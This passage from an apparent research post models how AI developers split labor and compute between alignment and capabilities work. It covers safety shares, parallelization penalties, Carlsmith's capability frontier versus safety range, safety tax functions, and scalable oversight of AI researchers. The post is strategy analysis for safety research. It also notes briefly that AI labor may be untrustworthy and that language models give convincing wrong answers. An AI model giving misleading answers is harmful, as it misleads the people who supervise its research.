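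The tradeoff gets worse as alignment's share of inference compute rises. Raising it from 20% to 50% makes alignment research 1.4 times as fast but slows labor-driven capabilities research by a further 16%.

Suppose a company gives alignment a 3% share and is two years away from a dangerous level of capability, with progress that depends entirely on labor. If the workforce is fixed at 100,000 and λ is 0.37, it will reach that level with about 21% of the alignment task done. At a 20% share, it gets there eight weeks later with 42% done, and would then have to hold back for about another three years to finish. At a 50% share, it gets there almost seven months later than at 3%, with 70% done.

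Eight weeks may still be too long for a company with a close rival. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models this choice as a game in which each developer divides its spending between performance, which makes it more competitive, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster. In equilibrium, no developer would want to change its division on its own, but all of them may spend less on safety than they would if they could raise their spending together. A company two months ahead could move to 20% without losing its lead, but one that is level with its rivals would fall behind.

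*Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes lowering the cost of safety by using expensive, specialized agents only for the fewer than 1% of tasks that could lead to a catastrophe. If 1% of tasks cost 20 times as much, a company's total cost would rise by 19%, compared with 1,900% if every task did. This would make safe operation much easier to afford in a competitive market, but it wouldn't reduce the research needed to build the specialized agents.

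The 1.9-fold gain also assumes that experiment compute grows along with the labor. If a company moves AI researchers to alignment but gives them no more chips for experiments, the gain is smaller. In the two-input model with σ equal to 1 and an exponent of 0.3 on experiments, the gain falls to about 1.6-fold.

### Two feedback loops

Both kinds of research change while the company decides how to divide its labor, because each generation of AI systems does more of the work on the next. In an April 2025 talk at Anthropic, published online as *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Carlsmith described the problem in terms of two quantities. The capability frontier is the most powerful system a developer has built, and the safety range is the level of capability the developer knows how to make safe. The frontier has to stay below the safety range all the way to superintelligence.

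In the capabilities feedback loop, better AI systems speed up the development of still better ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a condition for this loop to keep accelerating on its own. Three numbers multiplied together have to exceed 1:

- how much algorithms eventually improve for each 1% increase in research effort
- how much research effort grows for each 1% increase in AI capabilities
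- how much capabilities grow for each 1% improvement in algorithms

In Whitfill and Wu's notation, the first number is λ ÷ (1 − φ), where φ describes how quickly further improvements get harder to find. If λ is 0.37 and the other two numbers are 1, φ has to be above 0.63. A severe parallelization penalty therefore slows the capabilities loop as well. Trammell adds that if ways of coordinating AI researchers improve too slowly, automation may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

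The safety feedback loop uses AI labor to get better at handling more capable AI, through alignment research, better risk assessment and better coordination between people. In this model, it is at a disadvantage to capabilities research, which enlarges its own workforce by finding better algorithms that let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. Alignment research can raise q by making AI labor trustworthy enough to use, but it mostly doesn't increase the number of AI researchers a company can run.

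In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith says the most frightening scenarios are those where AI massively accelerates capabilities while safety still depends on a small number of slow humans. He wants developers to aim first for AI systems that can safely do alignment research at least as well as top human experts. In the model, this means raising q to 1 or more. Even then, a developer could still fail if it ran out of time or put too little computing power, staff or money into the work.

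Carlsmith sees two ways to keep the frontier below the safety range. The safety loop can outpace the capabilities loop, or it can help people restrain the capabilities loop. Raising the safety share helps with the first. In the example with 100,000 researcher-equivalents, raising it from 3% to 20% makes alignment research about 2.1 times as fast relative to labor-driven capabilities research. Growth in the workforce barely changes this ratio, because both sides grow together, so the eight months saved in the growing workforce understate the effect of the higher share. But the ratio only helps if it is high enough, and Carlsmith thinks restraint remains extremely important even if automation succeeds, because rushing through alignment research in the middle of an intelligence explosion would be very dangerous.

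### When safety needs the most effort

The 20-year task stays the same size however capable AI becomes, but real alignment problems may not. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Safety tax functions* distinguishes problems that people can solve once from those that keep growing with the technology. Error-correcting codes, for example, solved the problem of noisy signals and take very little effort to use. Computer security needs continual work because each new system gives attackers new ways in. Many problems are a mix of the two, and need a large effort at first and a smaller permanent one afterwards.

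Suppose more capable AI makes the task grow each calendar year by as much work as the original 500 people could do in two years. With λ at 0.37 and a fixed AI workforce, a company with a 3% share does 2.05 years' worth of work each year, so it would need almost 400 years to finish. With a 20% share, it does 3.9 years' worth and finishes in about ten years, and with a 50% share it finishes in under six. A moderate increase in the share can therefore determine whether the company ever catches up.

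Cotton-Barratt measures the required effort as a safety tax, which is spending on safety divided by spending on capabilities. If these are the only two kinds of spending, a 3% safety share is a tax of 3.1%, a 20% share is 25%, and a 50% share is 100%. He expects the required tax for AI to peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent.

He reasons that systems only about as capable as people have limited ways to cause an existential catastrophe. By the time of strong superintelligence, earlier research will probably have found ways to build safe systems that take little extra effort. In between, AI may have automated capabilities research to a superhuman level while lagging on safety research, partly because capabilities have better metrics. He isn't very confident in this picture. The peak would be lower for a developer who found a lasting solution early, and higher for one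 who discovered that its methods stopped working on superintelligent systems.

If he is right, a constant safety share is a poor plan unless it is high enough for when the tax peaks. His framework counts total investment up to a given level of capability, so research done before the peak also helps meet the requirement. This supports Cotra's case for raising the share gradually, since a company that waits until the peak has to do the most work when capabilities are moving fastest.

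### What human work is worth before crunch time

Some people think most alignment research done today hardly matters because AI labor is going to grow. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* traces this view to an additive model, in which alignment requires a certain amount of research and it doesn't matter whether people or AI systems do it. The formula at the start of this section is additive. In a multiplicative model, people increasingly direct and judge the AI's work, so the value of AI labor depends on how well those people understand the subject.

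Even in the additive model, the value of present work depends on λ. In one year, 500 people complete a twentieth of the 20-year task. If the company later has 100,000 researcher-equivalents and gives alignment a 20% share, that year of early work saves nine days when λ is 1 and three months when λ is 0.37. Present work is therefore marginal only if AI researchers work well in parallel as well as being numerous. The case for pausing AI development at crunch time instead of doing the research now also depends on how well they work in parallel. A one-year pause at a 20% share would be worth about four years of work by people alone when λ is 0.37, compared with 41 years when λ is 1.

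One way to write the multiplicative model is:

pace ∝ U × (s × q × N)^λ

U stands for how well people can direct and judge the research. Doubling U doubles the pace, however much AI labor there is. With λ at 0.37, doubling the pace through AI labor alone takes 6.5 times as many researcher-equivalents, nearly the same increase as going from a 3% share to 20%. On this model, what people learn now could be worth more than the results they publish.

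Whether the additive or the multiplicative model fits better depends on how long people remain necessary. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) suggests that agents might produce more in a month than a field can read in a year, leaving people unable to tell what is already known. AI developers could likewise struggle to evaluate changes before the next round of development builds on them. In a scenario from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, AI takes over human-only tasks so slowly that the remaining ones eventually set the pace of all research. This is closer to the multiplicative model, although the remaining tasks needn't involve supervision. If AI systems learn to check each other's work reliably, the additive model becomes more accurate.

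People who accept the multiplicative model still disagree about what to do now. In one reply to the post, a commenter considers a researcher who wants AI to solve a particular alignment problem. She could study the problem herself, so that she can supervise the AI as she would a graduate student. Or she could work on scalable oversight, which would let a company use more powerful models at the same risk of catastrophe. The commenter expects oversight work to help more with her own problem, because they think a lack of expert supervisors won't hold research back for long, whereas weak oversight could keep a company from safely using its more powerful models. Better oversight would also help with other researchers' problems.

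The post's author objects that nobody can measure the risk of catastrophe well enough to hold it constant, and that learning to measure it would take the kind of basic research the commenter puts second. The commenter answers that a developer only needs to compare particular plans for particular models, and could ask whether its safety team is equally worried by both plans. That seems workable when the plans are similar, but less reassuring for a model much more capable than any the team has studied, because the team may be equally worried only because it knows equally little about both plans.

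Another commenter finds language models useful only for questions he can almost answer himself, because he often gets several convincing wrong answers before a right one. He suggests that AI may worsen the work of people who can't recognize the wrong answers. If this remains true of AI researchers, U can be negative, and adding labor moves research in the wrong direction faster.
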